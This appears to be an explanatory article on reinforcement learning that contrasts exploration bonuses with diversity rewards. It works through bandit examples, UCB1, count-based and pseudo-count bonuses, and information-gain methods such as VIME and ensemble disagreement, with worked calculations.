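# Exploration bonuses and diversity rewards: two different reasons to change what a reinforcement learning agent is paid for

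## Two reasons to add a second term to an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what happens, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. It then adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Designers choose how the reward is calculated, which is their main way of specifying what they want the agent to do.

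Many designers also reward the agent for something besides the task, such as visiting places it has not seen or choosing its actions more randomly. They do this for two different reasons, though researchers often use the same words for both. One is that the agent lacks information, and the extra reward encourages it to collect some. The other is that the designer wants the agent's behaviour to stay varied, however much the agent already knows. An agent with the wrong kind of extra reward may keep trying different actions when it has nothing left to learn, or settle into one routine when its designer wanted several.

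### A machine with several levers

The simplest problem of this sort is a gambling machine with several levers, each of which pays out a coin with a fixed probability that the player does not know. Researchers call it a multi-armed bandit because slot machines were nicknamed bandits for taking people's money (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

Suppose there are two levers. The left one pays a coin half the time and the right one six times in ten. A player who knew these odds would always pull the right lever, but a player who doesn't has to use some pulls to learn them, and each pull of the left lever costs a tenth of a coin on average.

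Exploring too little can lose far more reward. An agent might try each lever once and from then on pull whichever has the better average so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4, or one in five, the left lever gives a reward on its first try and the right lever does not. The right lever's average is then zero and the left lever's average always stays above zero, so the agent pulls the worse lever forever. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the learner's decisions determining which rewards it observes, so that gathering informative data competes with earning reward, a conflict called the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

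A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each situation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. The task reward measures what the designer wants done. In the lever example, it is the coins.

Most tasks have more than one situation. In a maze, the right move depends on where the agent stands, and the move changes where it will stand next. The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each action in each state. The lever machine is the special case with a single state. Since actions now have delayed effects, the agent has to look beyond the next reward to the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

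G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every starting state.

### Why a fully known task has a deterministic best policy

If the agent knows the odds and pulls the right lever with probability p, it earns an average of 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p coins per pull, which is largest when p = 1. The same reasoning holds for any number of levers, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest value being averaged.

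It also extends to tasks with many states. In each state, every action has an expected return, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. An agent that randomises in that state gets a weighted average of these returns, so it does at least as well by always taking the action with the highest one. Making that replacement in every state gives a deterministic policy that is as good as any other. Murphy gives the general result that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

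Several deterministic policies may be equally good, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single stochastic policy could combine them. But the task reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the combination.

There are exceptions, and they all break an assumption of the standard model. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives two. The first is playing against an opponent, since a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to anyone who notices. The second is an unknown goal. If a cookie is hidden in one of two jars, a policy that always opens the left jar may never find it. A policy that opens the correct jar with probability q on each attempt needs 1/q attempts on average, and Eysenbach and Levine prove that it is best to open each jar with probability proportional to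 the square root of the agent's belief that the cookie is there. So an agent that is 80% confident in the left jar should open it with probability 2/3, which takes 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 2 for a coin toss.

This second case is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the agent follows the same rule on every attempt. An agent that could remember finding the left jar empty would open the right one next, and would need only 1.2 attempts on average. The randomness mostly makes up for the missing memory. Outside cases like these, a designer who wants varied behaviour has to reward it separately.

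### The augmented reward

The usual way to pay for anything beyond the task is to add it to the reward:

augmented reward = task reward + β × added term

The weight β sets how much the added term counts. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) write the same sum, using the common labels "extrinsic reward" for the task reward and "intrinsic reward" for the added term.

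The agent trains on the sum of the task reward and the added term, and the best policy for that sum may not be the best policy for the task. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) warn in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an added term that persists may pull the trained policy away from the optimal one. Whether this is a problem depends on why the designer added the term.

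### What more experience can and cannot remove

An agent at the lever machine does not know the odds, and even if it did, it could not predict whether the next pull will pay out. Its uncertainty about the odds is epistemic, which means that more experience can remove it. The uncertainty that would remain is aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the world, so no amount of experience removes it. Murphy describes the two as reducible and irreducible noise.

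More pulls reduce the agent's uncertainty about how often a lever pays, but they don't make the payout of a single pull less random. Suppose the agent starts by treating every payout probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the left lever. The standard deviation of that belief is 0.29. It falls to 0.14 after ten pulls and five coins, and to 0.016 after a thousand pulls and 500 coins. The lever still pays half the time, so the payout of a single pull still has a standard deviation of 0.5 coins.

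Caron and colleagues argue that some added terms do not separate the two reasons. For instance, a term that rewards any surprising outcome can keep rewarding the agent for visiting noisy parts of its environment that it already understands.

### The fully informed agent

An exploration bonus is a term added to the reward that is meant to make the agent gather information it lacks, while a diversity reward is meant to keep the agent's behaviour varied, whether or not it has anything left to learn.

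The two reasons differ in how much reward the added term should give an agent that already knows the probability of every transition and reward in its world, though not how each chance event will turn out.

An agent with no epistemic uncertainty left should receive no exploration bonus. Caron and colleagues make it a design requirement that the bonus fade to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings work. The agent should still receive a diversity reward, because the designer's reason for wanting variety doesn't depend on how much the agent knows.

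Once an exploration bonus has faded to zero, the informed agent pulls the right lever every time and earns 0.6 coins per pull. A simple diversity reward, the entropy bonus, leads to different behaviour because it is larger the more randomly the agent chooses. An even toss between two levers has an entropy of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and always pulling the same lever has an entropy of zero. With β = 0.2, sticking to the right lever still earns 0.6, while the even toss earns 0.55 in coins plus 0.14 for entropy, or 0.69 in all. The agent therefore does better by mixing, although it loses a twentieth of a coin per pull. That loss would be a fault in an exploration bonus, but the designer of a diversity reward accepts it in return for varied behaviour.

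In the workshop poster *Does behavioral diversity in intrinsic rewards help exploration?*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni distinguish two purposes for adding a term to the reward. Some terms encourage exploration by reducing uncertainty about the environment. Others encourage diverse behaviour so that the agent is more robust, adapts quickly and can solve tasks by combining smaller skills. Kayal and colleagues note that the two areas have rarely been studied together. On robustness, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that training with an entropy term, on a suitably modified task reward, maximises a lower bound on the reward the agent receives when an adversary can alter the rewards or the dynamics within limits.

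An agent facing such changes is not fully informed, but the knowledge it lacks concerns a future world that it cannot sample during training. No amount of experience in the present world will therefore remove the reason for variety.

The test concerns what a term is for, and a term can fail at its purpose. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. The display produces random digits and colours according to probabilities the agent already knows. They prove that a reward for surprising observations favours only policies that skip the inspection, for any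 discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The agent would keep receiving reward from the display without learning anything, a problem better known as the noisy TV, so the term would fail a designer who added it to make the agent learn.

Shrinking β towards zero on a schedule phases out any second term, including a diversity reward, so it doesn't distinguish exploration bonuses from diversity rewards. The term fades because of the schedule, not because of what the agent has learned.

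### Why the two get mixed up

Early in training, the two purposes are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, because an agent that has pulled each lever only a few times will keep switching under either kind of term. Once the odds are clear, the agent with an exploration bonus settles on the best lever, while the agent with a diversity reward keeps using several.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Murphy calls an exploration bonus an intrinsic reward. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, put bonuses and intrinsic motivation in separate categories, and also count choosing actions purely at random as exploration. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), on training language models to reason, rewards diversity, calls that reward intrinsic and gives exploration as its aim.

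Researchers disagree about whether fading is good. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, criticizes several exploration methods because their rewards vanish and so cannot sustain exploration. This is close to the opposite of what Caron and colleagues require. Vanishing is a problem if the reward runs out before the agent has learned enough. But Yuan also observes, in discussing the lever problem, that the agent needs no further exploration once it has estimated every lever accurately. *SuS* (2026) presents two separate but compatible goals as desirable: a shrinking intrinsic reward, which lets the agent concentrate on the task, and lasting diversity among the strategies it uses.

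The term "exploration bonus" also covers bonuses that never fade. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which measure novelty against everything the agent has experienced, from episodic ones, which reset with each run of the task. Because an episodic bonus resets, even a fully informed agent receives it again on every run.

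The entropy bonus is perhaps the most confusing case, because designers add it for either reason. Eysenbach and Levine are sceptical of the exploration motive. They note that standard methods can produce random policies without an entropy term, and that researchers in many papers train a stochastic policy with the bonus and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. Those researchers presumably did not want the randomness for its own sake.

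The 2025 study by Kayal and colleagues is a good example of current usage. It treats all intrinsic rewards as ways of imposing diversity, and sorts them into four levels under two questions. "Where to explore?" covers the levels of states and of states plus dynamics, and "How to explore?" covers policies and skills. The fully informed agent cuts across this scheme:

| Level | What the added term pays for | What a fully informed agent receives |
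|---|---|---|
| State | Reaching seldom-visited states, or spreading visits evenly over states | Payment for rarity dwindles as visits mount; payment for even spread continues |
| State + dynamics | Transitions that the agent predicts badly, or that change its model of the world | Nothing for changes to the model; prediction errors can keep paying where outcomes are random |
| Policy | Choosing actions more randomly | Payment continues |
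| Skill | Behaving in several ways that are easy to tell apart by the states they reach | Payment continues |

The "How" levels correspond fairly well to diversity rewards, but the "Where" levels do not correspond to exploration bonuses, because each includes some terms that fade as the agent's knowledge grows and others that need not. Kayal and colleagues say that exploration is not the main goal of the skill-level method they chose. In their experiments on small grid worlds, that method mostly did little to help the agent solve the task.

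## Count-based bonuses and how they shrink

The simplest exploration bonuses are based on counts. The agent tracks how often it has tried each action or visited each state, and receives a bonus that falls as the count rises. An exploration bonus should shrink in this way as the agent gains experience. But the number of visits only approximates what the agent knows, and the approximation can be poor.

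### Optimism under uncertainty

An agent that tries each lever once and then always picks the one with the highest average payout can abandon the better lever after one unlucky pull. One remedy is to judge each lever by the highest average payout that is still plausible given the pulls so far. Researchers call this optimism under uncertainty.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why count-based bonuses work. For each lever, the agent computes a confidence interval, a range around the observed average reward that very probably contains the true average. It pulls the lever whose interval has the highest upper end. If that interval is narrow, the lever must be close to the best available. A lever with a wide interval may turn out to be a bad choice, but pulling it gives the agent information it lacked.

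The width of the interval depends on the number of pulls, n. If single payouts have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent payouts has a standard deviation of σ/√n, because high and low payouts partly cancel out. Halving that standard deviation takes four times as many pulls. For a lever that pays one coin half the time, σ is 0.5, so the average is typically off by 0.05 after 100 pulls and 0.025 after 400.

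Strehl and Littman derive their confidence interval for the average reward from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. After n pulls, the true average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that margin is 0.14 after 100 pulls and 0.07 after 400.

A bonus that shrinks faster than the error in the estimated payout can end exploration too early. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus is at most β/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour within a reasonable amount of experience. With β = 1, such a bonus is at most 0.1 after ten pulls, when the average payout of the lever described above is still typically off by 0.16.

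### UCB1

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned optimism into a short rule called UCB1. After trying every lever once, the agent always pulls the lever with the largest value of

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has pulled that lever, t is the total number of pulls across all levers, and ln is the natural logarithm. Pulling a lever raises its n and shrinks its bonus. While the agent pulls other levers, t rises and its bonus slowly grows, so the agent eventually pulls that lever again.

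Auer and colleagues prove that if a lever's average payout is Δ below the best, the agent will on average pull it at most 8 ln t / Δ² plus about four times in t pulls. For levers that pay 0.5 and 0.6 on average, the limit is roughly 800 ln t. This limit is uninformative for the first 7,100 pulls because it is larger than t. After a million pulls, the limit is about 11,100 pulls of the worse lever, or 1.1% of the total.

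The agent needs to keep trying levers that have done badly, because if it gave up each one for good after a fixed number of disappointing pulls, it would run a fixed risk of giving up the best one. Auer and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins, which implies that if a strategy does well whatever the odds, the number of times it pulls the worse levers must grow at least in proportion to ln t. For the two levers here, the minimum is about 49 ln t pulls in the long run, far below the 800 ln t that UCB1's guarantee allows.

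In experiments with 100,000 pulls, Auer and colleagues found that a version of UCB1 that also accounts for how much each lever's payouts vary did substantially better, though they could not prove a limit for it. They also tested an agent that explores at random with a probability that falls as 1/t. It usually did best when they tuned it to the particular machine, but it quickly got worse when they tuned it badly.

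### A bonus of one over the square root of n

Strehl and Littman use a simpler bonus, β/√n, which has no logarithm. To see how it behaves, take β = 1 and the same two levers, and suppose for simplicity that the observed averages already equal the true ones. The agent then pulls the left lever only while

0.5 + 1/√n(left) > 0.6 + 1/√n(right)

After 100 pulls, the left lever's bonus is 1/√100 = 0.1, exactly the gap between the two levers' rewards. Its total is then 0.6, while the right lever's total is always slightly more than 0.6, so the agent never pulls the left lever again. The agent makes the hundredth pull of the left lever only after nearly four million pulls of the right one.

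The same calculation for UCB1 gives a different pattern:

| Pulls of both levers | Pulls of the worse lever with the bonus 1/√n | Pulls of the worse lever with UCB1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57 | 249 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 877 |
| 100,000 | 94 | 1,732 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 2,494 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 3,111 |

With UCB1, the agent keeps returning to the worse lever, but less and less often. It chooses that lever about once in 14 pulls between the thousandth and the ten-thousandth pull, and about once in 14,600 between the millionth and the ten-millionth.

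The bonus without the logarithm costs the agent at most ten coins in this idealised case, but real averages fluctuate. The right lever has about a 1% chance of paying nothing in five pulls. Its average plus its bonus would then be 0.45, less than the left lever pays on average, so the agent would probably never try it again. With UCB1, the right lever's bonus would grow until the agent pulled it again.

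### Paying the bonus as reward

UCB1 uses its bonus only to choose the next lever. The bonus is not part of the reward that the agent is trying to accumulate. Strehl and Littman instead add the bonus to the reward. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from experience, and then calculates the value of each action as

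value = estimated reward + β/√n + γ × expected value of the best action in the next state

The value of the next state includes the bonuses available there and in later states, so a bonus several steps away raises the value of every action on the way to it.

Suppose an agent has opened each of two doors 10,000 times, and ten steps behind the left door is a switch it has pressed once. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, each door has a bonus of 0.01 and the switch has a bonus of 1. If the agent used bonuses only to choose its next action, they would not favor either door. If it treats bonuses as reward, the switch adds 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, to the value of the left door.

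The distinction makes no difference on the lever machine. The machine has only one state, so the value of the next state is the same whichever lever the agent pulls.

The agent's own visits will shrink the bonuses it plans to collect, but Caron and colleagues note that future counts are hard to build into a plan. Strehl and Littman's calculation treats the present counts as fixed. For example, if an action tried once leads back to the same state, the calculated bonus is 1 on every future step, for a total of 100 when γ = 0.99. The agent would actually collect about 16, because the count would rise with every repetition. The calculation is therefore too optimistic, and the agent corrects the error by trying the action and recalculating.

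Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, their agent acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps, and that this number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The bad steps can occur at any time, since the agent may take very long to reach some part of its world. The agent also doesn't have to detect when it has finished learning.

In the version they analyse, the agent also stops counting after m tries of an action, so the bonus never falls below β/√m. Once every action has reached that floor, the bonus is the same on every step. In a task that never ends, this does not change which policy is best, so the bonus stops influencing behaviour even though it is still above zero.

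### Each bonus vanishes, but the total keeps growing

With β = 1, the bonuses for n visits to one state add up to 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n. Viteri and colleagues use the fact that this sum lies between 2√(n + 1) − 2 and 2√n. The lower limit follows from

√(k + 1) − √k = 1/(√(k + 1) + √k) < 1/(2√k)

Each bonus 1/√k is therefore larger than 2(√(k + 1) − √k). If we add these differences from k = 1 to n, everything cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves 2√(n + 1) − 2. A similar argument gives the upper limit.

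If the bonus for the nth visit to a state is 1/√n, the 100th visit earns 0.1 and brings the total to about 18.6. The 10,000th visit earns 0.01 and brings the total to about 198.5. The bonus per visit and the average bonus both tend to zero, but the total grows without limit.

How much the bonus matters in the long run therefore depends on how the designer adds up rewards. Viteri and colleagues study a bonus of this kind in a world with four possible observations. They prove that every policy has an infinite total bonus and a long-run average bonus of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one policy to another under either measure. Over a fixed number of steps, however, the totals differ, so the agent can gain by choosing the policy with the largest total.

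### Counting things that never repeat

Exact counts are of little use in a video game, where the same screen may never appear twice. Every screen would have a count of zero and look equally new. Bellemare and colleagues solved this with pseudo-counts, which they derived from a program that learns to predict which screens the agent will see.

Let p be the probability that the predictor gives to a screen before the agent sees it, and p′ the probability it gives to the same screen immediately afterwards. If the predictor simply kept a tally, with N sightings of the screen out of a total of T, the two probabilities would be

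p = N/T and p′ = (N + 1)/(T + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues require these equations to hold for any predictor and solve them for N. The first gives T = N/p. Putting this into the second gives the pseudo-count:

N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p)

For example, if one sighting raises the probability from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is 1.94. If it raises the probability only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is 196. The predictor starts from the same probability in both cases, but in the second its estimate of how often the screen appears has nearly settled. A screen that resembles many earlier ones can also have a high pseudo-count the first time it appears.

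Pseudo-counts were tested on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the true count. Because it was only a fraction of the true count, a bonus based on it fades more slowly than one based on exact visits.

They then added a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01) to the reward in several hard-to-explore games. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past many traps to earn any points. With the bonus, the agent learned within 50 million frames to travel consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

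*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that pseudo-counts require the predictor to learn more slowly over time. Suppose instead that it always moved its probabilities 1% of the way towards the latest screen. A screen that made up 2% of the agent's experience would then have a pseudo-count of about 2, whether it had appeared a hundred times or a million. The bonus would stop fading and depend only on how rare the screen currently is. Though intended as an exploration bonus, it would work like a diversity reward, because the agent could keep earning it by spreading its visits over many screens.

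Recent work still links learned bonuses to counts. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) splits its bonus into a part that falls as 1/n and a part that measures how far the predictor is from the best one possible after n visits. The bonus can stay high after many visits if the predictor has been slow to learn. *Count Counts* (2025) applies count-based rewards to language models that are learning to reason.

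### Measurements of a fading bonus

In *PC-MLP*, Song and Sun (2021) measured how quickly this type of bonus shrinks in practice. Their agent describes each state-action pair by a list of numerical features, and the bonus is larger for combinations of features that its earlier policies rarely produced. If every state-action pair had its own feature, the bonus for a pair would fall roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits to it.

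Song and Sun trained the agent on Mountain Car, in which a car receives a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and a small penalty for using its motor. Over four runs, the average bonus per step fell close to zero within the first few rounds of training. They conclude that the agent had finished exploring. The agent did learn to reach the goal, which supports this conclusion, but the average covers only the states it visited during evaluation, so an agent that kept returning to familiar states would also have had a low average bonus.

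They also varied the weight of the bonus. On Mountain Car, a weight of 1 was too small to have any effect, probably because the penalty for using the motor outweighed the bonus. On a walking task with frequent rewards, the same weight was too large, while a weight of 0.1 improved the result. A bonus can therefore be too small or too large for a task even if it eventually fades.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports a later measurement of a bonus that rewards improvement in the agent's predictions instead of low counts. On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus declined gradually, then jumped at around 20 million steps when the agent entered a new region. A count-based bonus should show the same pattern, because every new state starts with a count of zero. A low average bonus may therefore mean only that the agent has not yet found the next new region.

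### Familiarity is not knowledge

A count measures how often the agent has been somewhere, but not how much it has left to learn there. An agent that already knew the odds of both levers would learn nothing by pulling the worse one, yet a bonus of 1/√n would still make it do so up to 100 times, at a cost of ten coins.

The problem is worse when a familiar random process has many possible outcomes. Suppose a display shows one of k pictures, chosen uniformly at random, and the agent receives a bonus of 1/√n based on how often it has seen that picture. After n views it has seen each picture about n/k times, so its total bonus is about k × 2√(n/k) = 2√(kn). A display with 100 pictures gives ten times the total bonus of one that always shows the same picture. After 10,000 views, the next picture still earns a bonus of about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the unchanging display, even if the agent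 knew all the probabilities from the start.

Viteri and colleagues prove that this can change the agent's choices. In the alarm environment, for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that collects the largest total bonus chooses the random display over the informative inspection. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* similarly criticizes methods that count visits within a single run, saying they tend to give high rewards to random or uninformative states early in exploration.

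Exact counts can also overstate how much an agent has left to learn, because they treat every pair of state and action separately, as Caron and colleagues note. If an agent knows that ten levers have identical odds, pulling one teaches it about all ten, but only that lever's bonus shrinks.

Caron and colleagues nevertheless describe counts as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They cite Bellemare and colleagues, who prove that one over the square root of the pseudo-count is at least as large as the information the predictor gains from a screen. This is only an upper limit on the information gained, so the bonus can be large when the agent gains almost none. The information is also about how often screens appear, and an agent can be uncertain about that while knowing exactly what its actions do.

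### Fading before the agent has learned enough

A state's count rises with every visit, whether or not the agent has learned to use what it found there. Bellemare and colleagues observe that their agent learned the values of its actions much more slowly than the predictor learned to recognise screens, and they warn that these learning speeds may be mismatched.

A ten-step corridor with a task reward of 1 at the end shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent's estimates start at zero, there is no discounting, and on each trip the agent moves its estimate for every state a tenth of the way towards its current estimate for the next one. After 50 trips, the estimate at the entrance is only 0.02, while the bonus at each step has fallen to 14% of its initial size. After 100 trips, the estimate is 0.55 and the bonus is down to 10%. If walking the corridor carries a penalty, the agent may stop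 going before the task reward has much influence on its choice at the entrance.

A larger β would keep the agent exploring for longer, but it would also prolong visits to places with nothing useful in them. Bellemare and colleagues instead changed how their agent learns. They combined its usual step-by-step updates with the total reward it received afterwards, so a distant reward could change the estimates for much earlier actions in a single update. This improved results both with and without the bonus. The agent Never Give Up instead adds a bonus that resets at the start of every run.

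## Information-gain bonuses and the value of information

A count-based bonus rewards the agent for going to places it has rarely visited, on the assumption that it will learn something there. An information-gain bonus rewards the learning itself. The agent keeps a probability for each way its world might work, updates those probabilities after every observation, and receives a bonus based on how much they changed.

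### Measuring what an observation teaches

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is. If it gives the possible worlds probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of its beliefs is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The base-2 logarithm gives entropy in bits. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and 1 bit when it considers two worlds equally likely. (The entropy bonus applies the same formula to the agent's choice of actions, not to its beliefs.) Information gain is how much the agent should expect an observation to reduce the entropy of its beliefs.

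Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The entropy of its belief is 1 bit. If the first flip is heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the coin favors heads from 0.5 to 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Tails raises the probability that the coin favors tails by the same amount, so the information gain from the first flip is 0.53 bits either way.

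Heads and tails were equally likely, so the outcome of that flip was uncertain by a full bit. The other 0.47 bits are aleatoric, because the agent could not have predicted the flip perfectly even if it had known which coin it held. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts agents that seek information about their world with agents that seek unpredictable observations, and notes that noise distracts the second kind.

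The second flip is worth less. If it agrees with the first, the agent becomes 99% sure of the answer. If it disagrees, the agent is back at 50:50. On average the entropy falls by another 0.21 bits, and later flips add less and less:

| Flip | Expected information from this flip (bits) | Expected total so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.862 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.922 |
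| 5 | 0.035 | 0.957 |

After ten flips the expected total is 0.997 bits.

### Why the total has a ceiling

The total can never pass 1 bit, because the agent had only 1 bit of uncertainty to lose. The proof uses the chain rule for information, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) sets out. Write W for the unknown world, Y₁ to Yₙ for the observations, and I(W; Y) for the information that Y gives about W. Then

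I(W; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = I(W; Y₁) + I(W; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(W; Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the expected information from one observation, given the earlier ones. The left side equals the initial entropy H(W) minus the entropy the agent expects to have left at the end. If the set of possible worlds is countable, the remaining entropy cannot be negative, so the sum on the right is at most H(W).

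The ceiling applies to the average over the agent's initial beliefs, and a single run can exceed it. Most methods reward the agent with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from its old beliefs to its new ones, which is the sum over worlds of new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability). This has the same average as the fall in entropy but is never negative. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the two flips give bonuses of 0.53 and 0.74 bits, a total of 1.27, although the agent knows no more than at the start. A bonus equal to the fall in entropy would be +0.53 and then −0.53. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) observe in *BAMDP Shaping* that this version is a difference between successive values of one quantity. Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel, so the ceiling holds on every run.

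The proof also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and that its initial entropy is finite. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* notes that the entropy is typically infinite when the possible worlds form a continuous range. For a lever whose payout probability could be anything between 0 and 1, the agent gains about 2.7 bits from the first 100 pulls and 6.0 bits from the first 10,000, and the total keeps growing. The information from the nth pull still shrinks, to roughly 0.72/n bits, which falls faster than the count-based bonus of 1/√n. Kolter and Ng's result implies that this is fast enough to risk ending exploration too early.

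Finally, an information-gain bonus fades only if the unknown quantity stays the same. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. If the designer rewards information about the current state of the world, including which face is up, every throw earns log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, forever. If the designer rewards only information about how the die behaves, the bonus runs out, because those rules don't change.

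### VIME

Exact updating is easy with two possible coins, but for a simulated robot the agent would need a probability for every possible way the robot's body could respond to its motors, and nobody can compute the updated probabilities exactly. Counting visits is also impractical. The states and actions of a walking robot in *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) take 26 numbers to describe, so dividing each number into only ten ranges would give a table of 10²⁶ counts.

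VIME instead trains a Bayesian neural network to predict the next state. Each weight in this network has a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation, rather than a single value. A narrow curve means the agent is confident about that weight. After each step, the program calculates how the curves would have to shift to fit the new observation. It measures this shift by the KL divergence, multiplies the result by a coefficient the designer chooses, and adds it to the task reward. If the mean of one curve moves by d while its standard deviation s stays the same, the divergence is d²/(2s²), so the same shift produces a larger bonus when the curve is narrower.

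In a demonstration, Houthooft and colleagues trained a network on one range of data and introduced data from outside that range just before the 10,000th round of training. The divergence jumped, then fell as the network learned to fit the new data, which is how an exploration bonus should behave.

They then tested VIME on three control tasks with very sparse rewards. One was a version of Mountain Car that rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal in any of the tasks, while agents with VIME reached it in most cases. VIME performed well over a wide range of bonus weights, though too large a weight made the agent prioritize exploration over the task.

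VIME divides each divergence by a typical value from recent runs, which can stop the bonus from fading as the model learns. If one place used to yield 0.02 bits and another 0.01, and they now yield 0.0002 and 0.0001, the typical value can shrink by the same factor, leaving the agent with the same bonuses as before. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the division is harmless because the variation in the divergence goes to zero once the model has learned everything, but smaller divergences don't guarantee smaller bonuses when the divisor shrinks too.

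### Disagreement within an ensemble

One can estimate what an agent doesn't know with less computation by training several predictors and seeing where they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five networks that started from different random weights and trained on different random samples of the agent's experience. The bonus was the variance of their predictions of the next state.

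The variance between the predictors' estimates falls even when outcomes are random, because every predictor converges on the same average. For a lever that pays out half the time, it is about 0.0025 after 100 pulls and 0.000025 after 10,000. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses disagreement to approximate expected information gain, and its agent plans ahead to reach places where the models will disagree.

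A given amount of disagreement means less where outcomes are noisy, because each observation there teaches the agent less. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, correct for this with the bonus

ln(1 + v₁/σ²) + ln(1 + v₂/σ²) + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the ensemble's predictions, one for each predicted quantity, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A quantity adds 0.69 to the bonus when its variance equals the noise variance, and 0.01 when its variance is a hundredth of that. The sum is an upper limit on the information gain.

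MaxInfoRL gives the agent this bonus and an entropy bonus for random actions, each with its own weight. The information bonus falls to zero once the agent has nothing left to learn, but the entropy bonus can remain. The entropy weight rises when the agent's actions become less random than a fixed target. The information weight rises when the agent seeks less information than a slowly updated copy of its own policy would. As the ensemble's predictions converge, both of these amounts of information approach zero, while the entropy target stays the same.

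Sukhija and colleagues report that MaxInfoRL matched or outperformed the other methods on nearly all of their simulated control tasks. Its advantage was clearest where large movements were penalized, which encourages an agent to stand still. One of the other methods tuned the weight of its bonus by a different rule, which quickly cut the weight to zero and left the agent too greedy. The main drawback of MaxInfoRL is the extra computation needed to train the ensemble.

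Bonuses calculated one step at a time can also count the same information twice. If an agent scores each flip of the coin using its current beliefs, a plan to flip twice scores 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 bits, but the two flips together provide only 0.74 bits on average. *CIG* (2026) applies the chain rule within a planned sequence of steps, so that each step is rewarded only for the information that earlier steps would not already provide. It estimates that information from disagreements between pairs of predictors.

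There is some evidence that looking ahead in this way helps. *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) compared an agent that planned whole sequences of informative actions with agents that received step-by-step bonuses, including one for information gain. The planning agent learned an accurate model of its environment fastest on three standard control problems.

Ensembles are also useful for choosing what to ask people. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds an ensemble to a reward model with about nine billion parameters and uses the resulting uncertainty estimates to choose which of a language model's answers to send for human feedback.

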